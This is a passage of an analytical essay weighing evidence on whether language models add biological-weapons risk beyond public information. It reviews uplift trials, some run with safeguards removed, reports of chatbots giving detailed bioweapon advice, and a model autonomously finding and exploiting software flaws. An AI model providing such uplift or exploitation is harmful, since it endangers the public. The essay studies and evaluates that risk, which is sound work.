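A model could add danger even when the information is public, if it helps people use that information. Tax rules are public, yet people pay accountants to work out which rules apply to them and to catch their mistakes. A patient attacker could study the public repair history of an open-source project without a model, and people who doubt that chatbots are dangerous make a similar point about biology. They argue that published papers already describe most of the relevant methods, so a model that only passes on what those papers contain adds no danger. This assumes that a model provides only access to information. Researchers can test that by measuring whether it also gives the kind of help an accountant does.

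### The search-engine argument

In a 2024 podcast interview, excerpted in *Highlights from Lex Fridman’s interview of Yann LeCun*, LeCun said that a growing number of studies showed a language model doesn't help someone build a biological or chemical weapon if they already have a search engine and a library. He added that having instructions for something is very different from building it. Even 50 experienced engineers with precise instructions for a rocket engine, he said, would blow up a dozen before one worked. He thought weapons likewise take real-world expertise that a model couldn't supply.

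The first part of his argument is about information and the second is about skill. The second doesn't depend on the content claim, because a model could produce new instructions that its user still couldn't carry out.

*The Shift in Rhetoric on AI and Biothreats*, from the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a think tank in Washington, recalls that in 2023 experts warned that chatbots would make bioterrorism easy. It argues that by 2024 closer study had shown that the experts had overestimated how hard the information was to get without a chatbot. It cites studies by OpenAI and the research organisation RAND, and a report by a US commission on biotechnology. ITIF concludes that banning open-source models would have been an overreaction, and favours biosecurity rules that apply whatever technology an attacker uses.

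The commission drew its conclusion about risk directly from a claim about content. *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (Peppin, Reuel and colleagues, 2025) quotes the commission as saying that models did not significantly increase the risk "as LLMs do not provide new information" beyond what is on the internet.

AI companies have used a similar defence. In April 2026, biosecurity experts who test chatbots told the New York Times that several of the chatbots had given them detailed advice on biological weapons. SFist's *Scientists Say AI Chatbots Gave Them Advice on Creating Biological Weapons* (2026) reports that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic answered that the outputs reflected public information and did not enable real-world harm, though they acknowledged continuing risks. One of the testers, the Stanford microbiologist David Relman, said a chatbot "was answering questions that I hadn't thought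 to ask it". A search engine gives much less help to someone who doesn't know what to look for.

Some sceptics implicitly accept that people differ in what they can find. Lentzos, Littlewood and colleagues (2024) write in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* that much or all of the information is available to anyone with "above average search capabilities", which leaves out many people. They also quote OpenAI's 2023 assessment of GPT-4, which named the model's ability to produce "publicly accessible but difficult-to-find information" as a key source of risk. Jasper Götting of SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, makes the same point in Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?*, where he contrasts typing one question and getting everything put together with "trying and probably failing to search for the pieces yourself".

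### Marginal risk and how to measure uplift

Both sides agree on the right comparison. Marginal risk is the danger a model adds beyond that of tools people already have, such as a search engine. Suppose that N people attempt something that would cause harm H, and that a model raises each one's chance of success from p₀ to p₁. The expected harm then grows by

N × H × (p₁ − p₀).

Uplift is the change from p₀ to p₁, the only part of this formula that a trial can measure. A model might also raise N by making an attempt look feasible to people who would not otherwise have tried.

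An uplift trial works much like a trial of a new drug:

1. Researchers recruit people like those they are worried about, often beginners, and assign them to two groups at random. This prevents the more able or more motivated people from choosing the model.
2. The control group can use the internet but no AI. The other group can use both. Researchers often switch off the model's safeguards, because they want to know what it could do for someone who got round them.
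3. Both groups attempt the same task, and experts score the results, preferably without knowing which group each result came from.

In a 2023 exercise at MIT, a few small groups of students used chatbots to plan how to obtain a dangerous virus, and within an hour they had alarming answers. Peppin and colleagues point out that the exercise had no control group using the internet alone, so it is hard to tell how much the chatbots helped.

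A single number from even a good trial can mislead. Suppose that 200 beginners try to pick a lock. One of the 100 in the internet group succeeds, and four of the 100 in the model group do. The model group's success rate is four times as high, but only three percentage points higher. With so few successes, the difference could also plausibly be luck. If the model had no effect, at least four of the five successes would still fall in the model group about 18% of the time.

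Researchers often report a third number, the odds ratio. The odds are successes divided by failures, so here they are 1/99 and 4/96, and the odds ratio is about 4.1. An easier lock could give nearly the same odds ratio with very different results:

| | Internet only | With the model | Ratio of success rates | Difference | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard lock | 1% | 4% | 4 | 3 points | 4.1 |
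| Easy lock | 50% | 80% | 1.6 | 30 points | 4 |

The formula for marginal risk uses the difference in success rates, but even a small difference can be dangerous. If H is a pandemic, three extra successes per hundred attempts would be a catastrophe.

### Trials of written plans

The studies behind the 2024 arguments compared written plans. In RAND's study, 45 participants with varying knowledge of biology and language models planned a hypothetical attack with or without a model. OpenAI's study tested GPT-4 with 100 participants, half of them biologists with PhDs and half students. According to Peppin and colleagues, neither study found a statistically significant uplift, meaning an improvement too large to attribute to chance. So LeCun and ITIF were right that the best evidence at the time showed no clear effect.

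ITIF presents RAND's result as showing that models do not increase the risk of an attack, but Peppin and colleagues say that RAND offered its findings as exploratory and did not rule out that later models would help attackers. A trial that finds no significant difference may be too small to detect one. In OpenAI's study, access to GPT-4 raised the average accuracy score by 0.88 points out of ten for the experts and 0.25 for the students. Those gains could be due to chance or to a small real effect.

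Results changed with 2025 models. Anthropic's *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (2025) describes trials in which people had up to two days to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. The control group had only basic internet resources, while the other participants also had Claude with its safeguards removed. Biodefence experts graded the plans against a detailed list of necessary steps. People with Claude 4 models, especially Opus 4, scored much higher and made far fewer mistakes that would have ruined the plan.

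Anthropic responds to the RAND result by saying that models improved greatly between late 2023 and mid-2025. It released Opus 4 with extra safeguards because it could no longer rule out that the model would help people with a basic scientific education, though it had not shown that the model would do so.

Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview, a 2026 safety report, describes trials with 33 participants in which biologists with PhD-level training earned 64% of the available marks with a model and 37% with the internet alone. The difference was statistically significant, but the graders considered none of the plans fully workable.

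These results are evidence against the premise that a model does no more than a search engine, since the control groups had search engines. They are weaker evidence on LeCun's second point, because nobody had to carry out a plan.

### Models against virologists

Troubleshooting is closer to practical work because it means working out why an experiment failed. SecureBio's Virology Capabilities Test has 322 troubleshooting questions. Each lists 4 to 10 statements, and a person or model must select all the true ones and no others to get the mark. Even with four statements there are 16 possible selections, so guessing rarely works.

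SecureBio gave three dozen leading virologists questions from their own specialities. They could use any resource except language models and colleagues, and they averaged 22%. Even a good virologist can score low, because judging nine statements out of ten correctly earns no credit. In early 2025, OpenAI's o3 did better than 94% of the virologists on the same test. Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism*, from May 2026, puts the latest models at 55% to 61%, about level with teams of the top human virologists. The skill claim is therefore false on this test, at least for individual experts.

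Uplift depends on whether a beginner can make use of such a model. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) studied 57 people with little or no experience of complex biological experiments. Ten, from fields such as English and philosophy, answered written questions for two months, alternating between having models and having only the internet. The other 47 knew some programming, and each usually did one long computer task, either with models or with only the internet. Participants had up to 13 hours for some tasks.

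The best-known result is that people with models were "4.16× more accurate". That figure is an odds ratio (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). Accuracy rose from about 5% to just over 17%, which is about 12 percentage points higher and roughly three and a half times the original rate. The effect is large by all three measures, but most answers were still wrong.

| Test | Beginners, internet only | Beginners with models | Experts, no models |
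|---|---|---|---|
| Virology Capabilities Test | 5.1% | 27.7% | 22.2% |
| Human Pathogen Capabilities Test | 10.4% | 41.3% | 31.0% |

Beginners with models beat the experts on three of the four tests for which Zhang and colleagues had expert scores. On the fourth, about molecular biology, the experts scored 32.5% and the assisted beginners 25.3%. The best model working alone scored 49.2% on that test, so the beginners failed to use much of the help available. People with models were also overconfident. When they said they were completely certain, they were right only about 45% of the time.

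The models didn't help with one task, a long virology design problem based on a published method. The researchers gave every participant the key paper. The internet group scored 58.2% and the model group 53.4%, which is no real difference. Zhang and colleagues suspect that a model would have helped mainly by finding that paper. The task had other problems, including missing instructions and some refusals by the models. But if Zhang and colleagues are right, LeCun's comparison holds for someone who already has the right document, and not for someone who doesn't know it exists.

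The study has clear limits. The participants knew which condition they were in, the results for the written questions came from only ten people, and the study included no laboratory work.

### Beginners in a real laboratory

Earlier public bench trials had ten participants or fewer. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a much larger one, which the non-profit Active Site ran in the summer of 2025. The 153 participants, mostly undergraduates, had at most two weeks of relevant laboratory experience. Over eight weeks, they worked alone on five tasks that together simulate making a virus from its genetic sequence. They had a fully equipped laboratory and safety training, but no written procedures and no teacher. Half could use only the internet, while the other half could also use the leading models from OpenAI, Anthropic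 and Google DeepMind, without the usual safety filters. Participants submitted samples under code names so that the assessors couldn't tell which group they came from.

The main measure was how many people completed all three core tasks. Four of the 77 people with models did (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without (6.6%).

The result surprised most of the specialists and experienced forecasters who had made predictions, according to a post by one of the trial's authors for METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models. The forecasters had expected about 12% of the internet group and 27% of the model group to succeed. Several people lowered their estimates of the risk somewhat after seeing the result.

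The trial had only nine successes in all, however, so it provided little information about the size of the effect. The confidence interval runs from a quarter of the internet group's success rate to 2.6 times that rate. Active Site explains in *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* that one or two lucky participants could have swung the comparison. Hong and colleagues calculate that their trial would have had only about a 36% chance of detecting a true odds ratio of 2.

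The researchers got more data by looking at separate tasks and smaller steps. In the model group, 68.8% succeeded at growing human cells, compared with 55.3% in the internet group, a difference just short of statistical significance. The model group also succeeded about six days sooner. It was ahead at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. Hong and colleagues analyzed all the tasks together and estimate that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% range from 0.74 to 2.62. So mid-2025 models probably helped a little, and an enormous effect is unlikely.

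Participants in both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model. Over the weeks, those without models became more convinced that one would have helped them, while those with models became less convinced that it did.

LeCun offers a natural explanation, that the participants lacked hand skills that no text could give them. Rodriguez, Mak and Admans tested it in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (November 2026) by going through the participants' notebooks and conversations with the models. They looked at a task in which people first had to choose the right pieces of DNA from a supplied set, which they could do entirely at a computer, and then join the pieces in the laboratory.

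Rodriguez and colleagues checked what people in the model group actually used in their last attempt. Only 29 had used a combination and a method that could have worked, and 12 of them finished the task, a success rate of 41% at the bench. Based on the original records, the rate would be 21% (12 of 56), which made hand skill look like the main obstacle. But those 56 were everyone who had requested the right pieces, and many of them had also requested wrong ones.

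They found that the models had often given wrong advice at the computer stage. Joe Torres, who co-authored the trial, told Hindustan Times that models would often "rapidly produce answers that looked plausible but were wrong". The 41% is probably too high an estimate for the whole group, since people who chose the right pieces may also have been better in the laboratory. Even so, part of the poor result came from errors that a better model would not make, and Rodriguez and colleagues report that models from 2026 no longer make several of them.

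The trial may understate or overstate the danger a model adds. Four new leading models came out during it, and METR notes that many participants may have been slow to learn how to use AI well. Four in ten of the model group never uploaded a photograph to ask what had gone wrong. But the researchers supplied the laboratory and materials, and participants didn't have to combine the separate tasks into one project, so a real beginner would face obstacles that these participants didn't.

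### Knowledge that is hard to write down

Public information lacks what specialists call tacit knowledge, the skill and judgement that people have but find hard to put into words. Sceptics argue that the need for this knowledge is the real barrier and that models can't supply it. Olvera argues in *Tacit Knowledge* that finding instructions was never the hard part of making a biological weapon. Biologists learn by apprenticeship, as plumbers and surgeons do, by failing repeatedly beside someone experienced. Even moving small amounts of liquid accurately depends on feel, and she reports that students sometimes need more than 50 attempts to get it right.

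Lentzos and colleagues note that states and terrorist groups that tried to make biological weapons found the process much harder than the published science suggests, partly because living organisms change and behave unpredictably. More of them would have succeeded if good instructions were enough.

Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak (2026), in *The Myth of the "Tacit Knowledge" Barrier*, reply that the term "tacit knowledge" groups together very different things. Weak tacit knowledge is expert judgement that could be written down but usually hasn't been. Somatic tacit knowledge is in the body, like the feel for a delicate movement. Communal tacit knowledge belongs to a team whose members work well together. They also sort skills by how long they take to learn. They estimate that a person can learn basic manual techniques in days with a teacher or weeks without one, while learning to diagnose an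 undocumented failure takes years. They argue that the simplest routes to misuse need only the basic skills, which high-school students learn every year.

The laboratory trials partly support both sides. Basic skills were easier to learn than sceptics had suggested, but the full sequence was still very hard. Experts had expected beginners to struggle to grow cells because it takes sterile technique and an eye for healthy cells, but more than half of the internet group managed it without any AI. In a small pilot by Anthropic in 2024, all eight participants did surprisingly well at basic laboratory work, with or without Claude. But about 94% of the participants in the Active Site trial failed to complete the three core tasks in eight weeks.

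If beginners can acquire hands-on skills without AI, those skills aren't part of the marginal risk a model adds. But the need for them also no longer protects anyone, so any help a model gives with planning and troubleshooting matters more.

Models could plausibly supply weak tacit knowledge, since the only obstacle is that nobody has written it down in a usable form. For example, in *Large Language Models Can Explain Experts Better Than Experts Themselves* (2026), a model put into words what experienced tutors do when a student makes a mistake, and inexperienced tutors used the resulting guidelines to write their own replies. But tutoring by text requires no hand skill, so the example doesn't carry over to somatic tacit knowledge, for which a video may be better than any written advice.

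Expert judgement is still difficult for models. *LabBench* (Reilly, Damon and McKinnon, 2026) contains 20 tasks built from the private records of real laboratories. In each task, a model receives everything the scientists knew at some point and has to choose the next experiment. In September 2026 the best models, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, met about 41% of the grading criteria. They interpreted past experiments well but rarely chose the right next one. When the researchers gave a one-sentence hint, the models often showed that they had the knowledge they needed. The grading rewards agreement with what the laboratory decided, so some reasonable alternatives may lose marks. Still, a beginner who relied on these models to direct a long project would often get poor advice and wouldn't know which advice was poor.

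### Where a model acts in the chain

Peppin and colleagues, who include academics and employees of the AI companies Cohere and Mistral, wrote the most thorough sceptical review. They describe an attack as a chain in which someone has to form the intention, turn an idea into biological data, turn the data into a living agent, grow and test it, and release it. Information helps mainly at the start, while the later stages require materials, equipment and trained people. The reviewers cite estimates that only about 30,000 people worldwide have the necessary skills and access. They conclude that the available evidence did not show that language models meaningfully increased the risk, and they ask researchers to study the whole chain. Sayash Kapoor, who co-wrote the review, and Arvind Narayanan similarly argue that AI safety in general depends on the setting in which people use a model.

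A little arithmetic shows what the argument needs. Suppose, purely for illustration, that a would-be attacker has an 80% chance of finding and understanding the information, a 10% chance of succeeding in the laboratory and a 10% chance of managing everything else. If these chances are independent, the attacker succeeds overall with probability

0.8 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.8%.

A model that guaranteed success at the information stage would raise the overall chance of success from 0.8% to 1%. A model that doubled the chance of success in the laboratory, and did nothing else, would raise it to 1.6%. The difficult later stages keep the overall chance low, but a model can still multiply it. The sceptics' conclusion also depends on believing that the information stage is already easy and that models don't help much with the hard stages.

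The first belief looks wrong for beginners. In the study by Zhang and colleagues, people with ample time and full internet access got about 95% of the answers wrong, and models helped them considerably. The evidence so far fits the second belief better. Peppin and colleagues complained that no study had connected access to a model with the later stages. Active Site's trial examined that connection for laboratory work and found at most a modest effect.

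Their review is also limited, as they acknowledge, to comparisons that tested models from early 2024 or before. They wrote that such models posed no immediate risk and called for better ways to study future ones. That is more cautious than claiming that a model can never add anything to public information. A model could also affect later stages without teaching anyone hand skills, for example by running specialist software. Lee, Worland and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLM Agents Select and Engage with Biological Tools?*, found that models can operate some biological design tools, though not reliably.

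In September 2026, the Stanford biologist Drew Endy judged the net effect of today's chatbots on biological risk to be relatively limited, according to Enikos' Greek summary of a *New York Times* analysis. He was more concerned about models designed specifically for biological research. The same summary reports that Anthropic had recently blocked requests about pathogens that seemed to come from state laboratories. People in such laboratories already have the equipment and hands-on skills that the beginners in Active Site's trial lacked, so that trial can't show how much a model would help them.

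## What does each account predict about new kinds of misuse?

Scientists in a state laboratory can already carry out many known methods, so a model would matter most to them if it came up with a new one. A beginner could become capable of new misuse if a model helped them get a known method to work. The data-based and capability-based accounts make nearly the same predictions about the beginner but very different ones about the scientists, so any prediction about "new" misuse needs to specify whether the method is new or only the user's ability to carry it out.

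### Three senses of "new"

Some misuse is new only because it lets people do a known harm that they couldn't do before, as when a chatbot helps a beginner get a published method to work. Both accounts predict this. On the data-based account, the help comes from descriptions of the method in the training data, so a model trained without them should offer little help. On the capability-based account, the help comes from the model's ability to explain, plan and spot mistakes, so a model trained without those descriptions could still help a beginner who pastes one in.

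In other cases, someone adapts a known method to a new target. Models probably found most of the previously unknown software flaws this way, since Mozilla saw no entirely new classes of flaw among Claude Mythos Preview's discoveries. The data-based account predicts that how well a model adapts a method depends mainly on how well its training data covers that method. The capability-based account predicts that success depends on general skill, such as understanding a program the model has just been given.

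Finally, a new misuse may depend on a method that nobody has published. A strict data-based account predicts that a model can't supply one. Popular Science's *This AI thinks it’s the 1800s* expresses this idea when it says that language models can't write about breakthroughs that haven't happened yet, and can at best repeat or synthesize researchers' predictions. A softer version predicts new methods only where the data already contain most of the ingredients. The capability-based account predicts that a model that makes discoveries in harmless subjects will become able to make harmful ones too.

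An idea can be unpublished even if someone has already thought of it. For example, Seunghyun Lee had privately discussed and dismissed the route that Mythos Preview later took to exploit a known flaw. Ideas that experts have kept to themselves are as good for testing a model as ideas nobody has had, and they are much easier to score.

### Six predictions

The accounts also disagree about what makes a model more dangerous. The data-based predictions in this table are strict and count only hazardous documents in the training data.

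| Change | Data-based account | Capability-based account | Evidence so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developers remove hazardous documents | Danger falls sharply | Danger falls only as far as ability does | Data-based account does well for facts, less well for skills |
| Developers use more computation on the same data | No change | Danger rises | Small models learned more structure; nobody has measured danger |
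| The model practises harmless tasks by reinforcement learning | No change | Danger rises | Kimi K3.1 Pro's attack score more than doubled, but some security material may have remained |
| The model gets search and tools | No change | Danger rises | Filtered models answered well with the missing papers in the prompt |
| An expert replaces a novice | No change | Danger depends on what the user lacks | Novices often failed to use the help a model could give |
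| Nobody has described the harm in any document | It doesn't occur | It occurs once models are able enough | It has occurred with software flaws; no public case of a new weapon |

The data-based account does best on filtering, at least for facts. The evidence in the other rows mostly supports the capability-based account, though it is indirect for computation and harmless practice.

The data-based account would be more accurate if it counted search results, practice tasks and the user's own knowledge as data, but an inspector would then have to examine the internet and the user as well as the training set. Tools would be even harder to count. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI Agents and Biological Tools* (2026) attributes much of the recent progress in biotechnology to specialised AI tools for biology. A language model that can run such a tool gains abilities that it did not get from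 its training text.

### Two models and a safe

The accounts can rank the same two models in opposite orders. Suppose the harm is opening a certain kind of safe, and the hazardous documents are locksmiths' manuals for it. Reader is a weak model trained on all the manuals. Solver is much better at engineering, but its developers removed every manual from its training data.

To open the safe, a person has to get the right method and then carry it out. Reader gives the right method 90% of the time. Solver has to work it out from general engineering and succeeds 10% of the time. The manuals are also online, so a user with a search tool gets the right method 90% of the time with either model. A beginner carries it out successfully 10% of the time with Reader's guidance and 60% with Solver's. A professional locksmith carries it out successfully 80% of the time with either.

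| User and tools | With Reader | With Solver |
|---|---|---|
| Beginner, no search | 0.9 × 0.1 = 9% | 0.1 × 0.6 = 6% |
| Beginner with search | 0.9 × 0.1 = 9% | 0.9 × 0.6 = 54% |
| Locksmith, no search | 0.9 × 0.8 = 72% | 0.1 × 0.8 = 8% |
| Locksmith with search | 0.9 × 0.8 = 72% | 0.9 × 0.8 = 72% |

Someone who inspects the training data will call Reader the more dangerous model in every row, because the training data are the same in every row. Someone who tests the models on beginners with a search tool will call Solver six times as dangerous. But someone who tests them without the search tool will call Reader more dangerous, slightly when the users are beginners and by a factor of nine when they are locksmiths. So a capability test can also give the wrong ranking if its conditions differ from those of real use. A locksmith with a search tool would succeed 72% of the time without a model,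 so for her neither model adds any risk.

The data-based ranking is right when the missing facts are hard to find elsewhere and the user can already apply them. If the manuals weren't online, searching wouldn't help, and the rows without search would apply to everyone. But for a new safe that no manual covers, Reader has nothing to recall. Solver still has some chance of working out a method, so it is the more dangerous model whether the user is a beginner or a locksmith.

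### A threat that nobody had published

To test whether a model can reveal a new danger, researchers need one that experts understand but that isn't in the model's training data. In late 2024, the MIT biologist Kevin Esvelt briefly had one. He belonged to a group that was about to publish a 299-page warning about mirror bacteria, hypothetical organisms built from mirror images of the molecules in ordinary life. The group had concluded that they could be catastrophic, although all its members had doubted this at first. Esvelt (2025), in *Foundation models may exhibit staged progression in novel CBRN threat disclosure*, describes an experiment he ran before the warning came out. (CBRN stands for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear.)

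Esvelt gave twelve people with graduate training in biology an hour to predict what would happen if someone released mirror bacteria. None of them knew about the warning. Ten could use the model Claude 3.5 Sonnet as well as web search, and two had only web search. Esvelt then questioned Sonnet and a smaller model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, himself, trying not to give away the answers. He scored everything against the unpublished report, including, for comparison, a 2010 magazine article about mirror organisms.

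| Source of the prediction | Average score out of 100 |
|---|---|
| The 2010 article | 36 |
| Two biologists with web search | 43.5 |
| Ten biologists with Sonnet and web search | 28.5 |
| Sonnet, questioned by Esvelt | 80.2 |
| Haiku, questioned by Esvelt | 5 |

The difference between the two groups of biologists was not statistically significant. Sonnet often misled its users with claims that the bacteria couldn't grow, which they mostly accepted. Esvelt asked the model for examples and had it reconsider its statements, whether or not they were accurate. Haiku did not change its answer that the bacteria couldn't survive anywhere.

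Esvelt proposes four stages that a model might pass through for any new threat:

1. It can't reason correctly about the threat, even when an expert who knows about it asks the questions.
2. It can do so when such an expert asks.
3. It could reveal the threat to an expert who doesn't know about it.
4. It could reveal the threat to someone with no relevant skill.

He places Haiku at Stage 1 and Sonnet at Stage 2. This result is hard for the strict data-based account to explain, because neither model had read the report, yet Sonnet reconstructed much of its reasoning. Who asked the questions also matters a great deal, and nobody could learn that from the training data.

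But Esvelt may have helped more than he meant to, because an expert who decides which answers to pursue can hint at the solution without stating it. He admits that he can't rule this out or be sure that he helped both models equally. Sonnet also did the grading, which could have been biased towards its own phrasing. Esvelt calls the experiment a case study because it had only twelve participants and covered one threat. He adds that models might skip stages, or be at different stages for different threats.

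Stage 2 is compatible even with *LLMs can't jump* (2026), in which Zahavy doubts that models can come up with new assumptions but not that they can work out the consequences. An expert who already suspects a danger supplies something like a new assumption, so a model could help her without coming up with one itself.

Two months after his paper, Esvelt reported the first Stage 3 result he had seen. It appears in his slides *Large Language Models and Biological Misuse*, published by California's State Assembly. This is weaker evidence than the experiment because it is one expert's judgement of one case, and it describes what he expected to happen rather than a laboratory result.

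### What developers have reported about novelty

In June 2025, OpenAI's head of safety systems, Johannes Heidecke, said the company was "more worried about replicating things that experts already are very familiar with", according to Futurism. He said the world did not yet face completely unknown biological threats. So his main concern was new users. OpenAI's post from that month also mentioned the danger of helping highly skilled people, according to Jackson (2025), in *OpenAI Warns Its Next AI Models May Help Bad Actors Create Bioweapons*.

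Heidecke's remark fits the content claim but doesn't support the risk claim, because he was explaining why OpenAI was adding safeguards. OpenAI rates a model "High" in biology if it could give meaningful help to novices with basic training. It gave GPT-5 this rating as a precaution, without definitive evidence that the model could give such help, and it rated GPT-5.6 High in July 2026.

New methods arrived sooner in computer security. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra, released in September, gives the model the company's top rating, "Critical". It says that, with the right tools and access, Astra can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and develop new ways to exploit them, without a person guiding each step. Two months earlier, OpenAI had judged GPT-5.6 to be below that level.

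Anthropic has separate thresholds for help with known chemical and biological weapons and help with new ones. In June 2026 it judged that Mythos 5 had not crossed the threshold for new weapons, but called this "a much less clear judgment" than for its earlier models. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Mythos 5.1, from September, reaches the same conclusion. Experts who tried to misuse the model found that it "rarely generates novel ideas" and kept returning to the same design no matter how they prompted it. It also made mistakes that users caught only if they knew how to challenge it. Esvelt's biologists had the same problem with a much older model.

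Another of Anthropic's exercises suggests that models can make expertise less scarce. Five teams, each pairing a biologist with an expert in language models, had 16 hours to plan how to protect a crop from a hypothetical engineered disease. Only two of the biologists specialized in plant disease. Their teams scored slightly higher, but graders couldn't reliably tell which plans were theirs, and one of the other teams got the highest score for innovation. All five teams used a model, so the exercise doesn't show how much it contributed, though seven of nine participants thought the task would have been impossible without it.

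So far, models seem better at helping people use known biological methods than at inventing new ones, as the data-based account would predict. But Anthropic explains its conclusion by weaknesses in the model's ideas, judgement and calibration. A later model could improve in these abilities without being trained on any more hazardous papers.

The conclusion is also less reassuring than it seems. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that the threshold for new weapons once covered models that could "significantly help" an attacker and now covers only those that can "functionally substitute" for scarce expertise. Anthropic calls the change a clarification, according to ConductAtlas' *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification*. Under the new wording, a model can significantly help skilled attackers and remain below the threshold. According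 to an outside review by MCNAIR, the September judgement also relies heavily on perhaps fewer than ten experts, only three of whom assessed help with chemical weapons.

### Training a model on the past

The best way to distinguish the two accounts would be to train a model only on material from before a certain date, then see whether it can make discoveries from after that date. The strict data-based account predicts that it will fail. The capability-based account predicts that more capable models will succeed more often, even with the same data. Researchers can run the test on harmless subjects and check the results against known discoveries.

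In February 2026, Demis Hassabis, a co-founder of DeepMind, proposed a famous version of this test, which checks whether a model with no knowledge from after 1911 can discover general relativity. Early attempts at such tests have mostly failed, according to *AI能否实现“爱因斯坦式”的科学突破* (张, 2026), which summarizes a report in *Nature*. Michael Hla trained a model called Machina Mirabilis on text from before 1900 and gave it clues, including Einstein's thought experiment about a lift. When he described an effect that helped lead physicists to quantum theory, the model once suggested that light breaks up into many independent pulses, which is close to the right idea. Usually it imitated the language of old physics without any sign of understanding it.

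*Can AI Follow In Einstein's Footsteps?* (2026) also suggests testing models in invented worlds with hidden laws, where no historical text can reveal the answer. 张 reports that Sendhil Mullainathan of MIT and his colleagues tried something similar. A model learned from many simulated planetary systems that all obeyed Newton's law of gravity, but it produced a different wrong law for each one. Mullainathan is more positive about AI mathematics. He considers the AI disproof of an 80-year-old Erdős conjecture in May 2026 a real conceptual advance, though one that drew on ideas already in the literature.

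The historical models are weak, however, so their failures are weak evidence about what a strong model could do with the same knowledge. *Introducing talkie* (Levine, Duvenaud and Radford, 2026) describes one of the largest, a 13-billion-parameter model trained on 260 billion tokens of English text from before 1931. By LeCun's estimate, modern models are trained on 40 to 400 times as many tokens. Talkie's training text was also full of scanning errors. In a controlled comparison, models trained on such scans learned only 30% as efficiently as models trained on text transcribed by people.

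Levine and colleagues tested whether models like this could write programs in Python, a language invented about 60 years after their training text ends. They sometimes could when the prompt included a few examples. One model was given a function that encodes a message by shifting each letter five places, and it wrote the function that decodes the message, which required changing a plus sign to a minus sign. All the correct programs were single lines or small changes to the examples. Modern models of the same size did far better, but the historical ones improved slowly as their size increased.

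Keeping later knowledge out is also difficult. Information about Franklin Roosevelt's presidency and the United Nations leaked into Talkie, because old documents can have wrong dates or modern introductions. *A Language Model from 1913* (2026) measures such leaks by testing models on 2,344 events from 1700 to 2025. A model that recalls events from after its cutoff must have been trained on later text, but failing to recall them is evidence against a leak only if the model can recall earlier events.

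An early cutoff lets researchers test for great discoveries, but it leaves too little text to train a strong model. They can use strong models if the cutoff is recent, but most of the discoveries made since then are small. Tests with recent cutoffs have given mixed results. *InquiTree* (2026) used 30 papers to test AI agents on scientific research, and every model except DeepSeek-R1 did worse on papers published after its cutoff. This favours the data-based account, though the models may have remembered answers from the earlier papers. *Scientific reasoning does not reliably translate into scientific forecasting in frontier AI* (2026) asked models to predict later results and reached the conclusion in its title. This is evidence against expecting general reasoning scores to predict discoveries.

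Training can improve this kind of prediction. He-Yueya, Singh and Gao (2026), in *GIANTS*, gave models the earlier papers that a later paper built on and asked for the later paper's main idea. They trained a small model on this task with reinforcement learning. A separate model that predicts citations ranked its ideas above those of the version without this training in 68% of comparisons, though an idea that would attract citations may still be wrong.

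### Discoveries that depend on rare facts

The most informative test so far concerns new materials. *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data* (Uzunoglu, Revsine and colleagues, 2026) fine-tuned two open-weight models on a database of materials as it stood in November 2024, then tested them on materials added by September 2025. Each question gave the chemical elements, some desired properties and a description of the crystal structure with the composition hidden. The model had to name the exact formula.

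The models found some of the later materials, and their success depended on how often they had seen each combination of elements in training. Uzunoglu and colleagues call an item that appears only once in the training data a monofact. When the researchers raised the share of monofacts without changing the number of examples, the models made more discoveries. The same happened when models proposed changes to DNA sequences, though in that test the researchers held back random examples instead of using a cutoff date.

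The theory behind this comes from an old method for estimating what a sample has missed. If a collector catches 100 butterflies and 20 of them belong to species she has caught only once, the chance that the next butterfly belongs to a new species is about 20%. In the same way, many monofacts suggest that much remains unseen, and a well-calibrated model will put a similar share of its probability on things it hasn't seen. Under further assumptions, Uzunoglu and colleagues prove that the expected share of discoveries in a model's output is at most

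β × (m + calibration error + a small sampling term),

where m is the share of monofacts and β is the highest chance that any plausible unseen candidate is true. If m is 20%, β is one half and the other terms are negligible, at most 10% of the output can be discoveries.

Some of the plausible new ideas a model generates beyond its training data are true, and the rest are false. If a share g is true, the model makes g/(1 − g) discoveries for each false idea, so a model that is right a tenth of the time produces nine false ideas per discovery. It is much easier to rule out false ideas about software flaws than about biology, which may partly explain why new methods have appeared in software first.

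Some of these results support each account. The formulas were absent from the fine-tuning data, and letting a model reason for longer produced more discoveries from the same training, as the capability-based account predicts. But longer reasoning didn't remove the dependence on monofacts. Training three or five times on the same examples helped models trained on few monofacts and hurt those trained on many. Models trained only on the DNA task did much worse at finding materials, so skill at discovery didn't fully carry over between subjects.

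The test has some weaknesses. A material can enter a database long after chemists first describe it, so some of the "discoveries" may have been in the models' pretraining data. In a second stage, the researchers trained the models on reasoning written by Claude Opus 5, which came out in 2026 and whose training data might have included the later materials. But the trend was present before that stage. Naming a formula from its elements and structure is also a much narrower task than finding a new theory.

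The relevant feature of the data was how often each combination of elements appeared, which has nothing to do with whether a document looks hazardous. Before training, an inspector could count the monofacts (combinations that appear only once) to help her estimate how often the model might find something new, but not whether the finding would be harmful.

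## If the danger lay in the data, would it still be an AI safety problem?

Suppose inspectors could do much better than count monofacts, and everything dangerous about a model came from hazardous material they could find in its training data. The objection that this is not an AI safety problem would still fail, because it treats three questions as one: what causes the danger, where someone can reduce it most easily, and who is responsible for it.

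### Cause, remedy and responsibility

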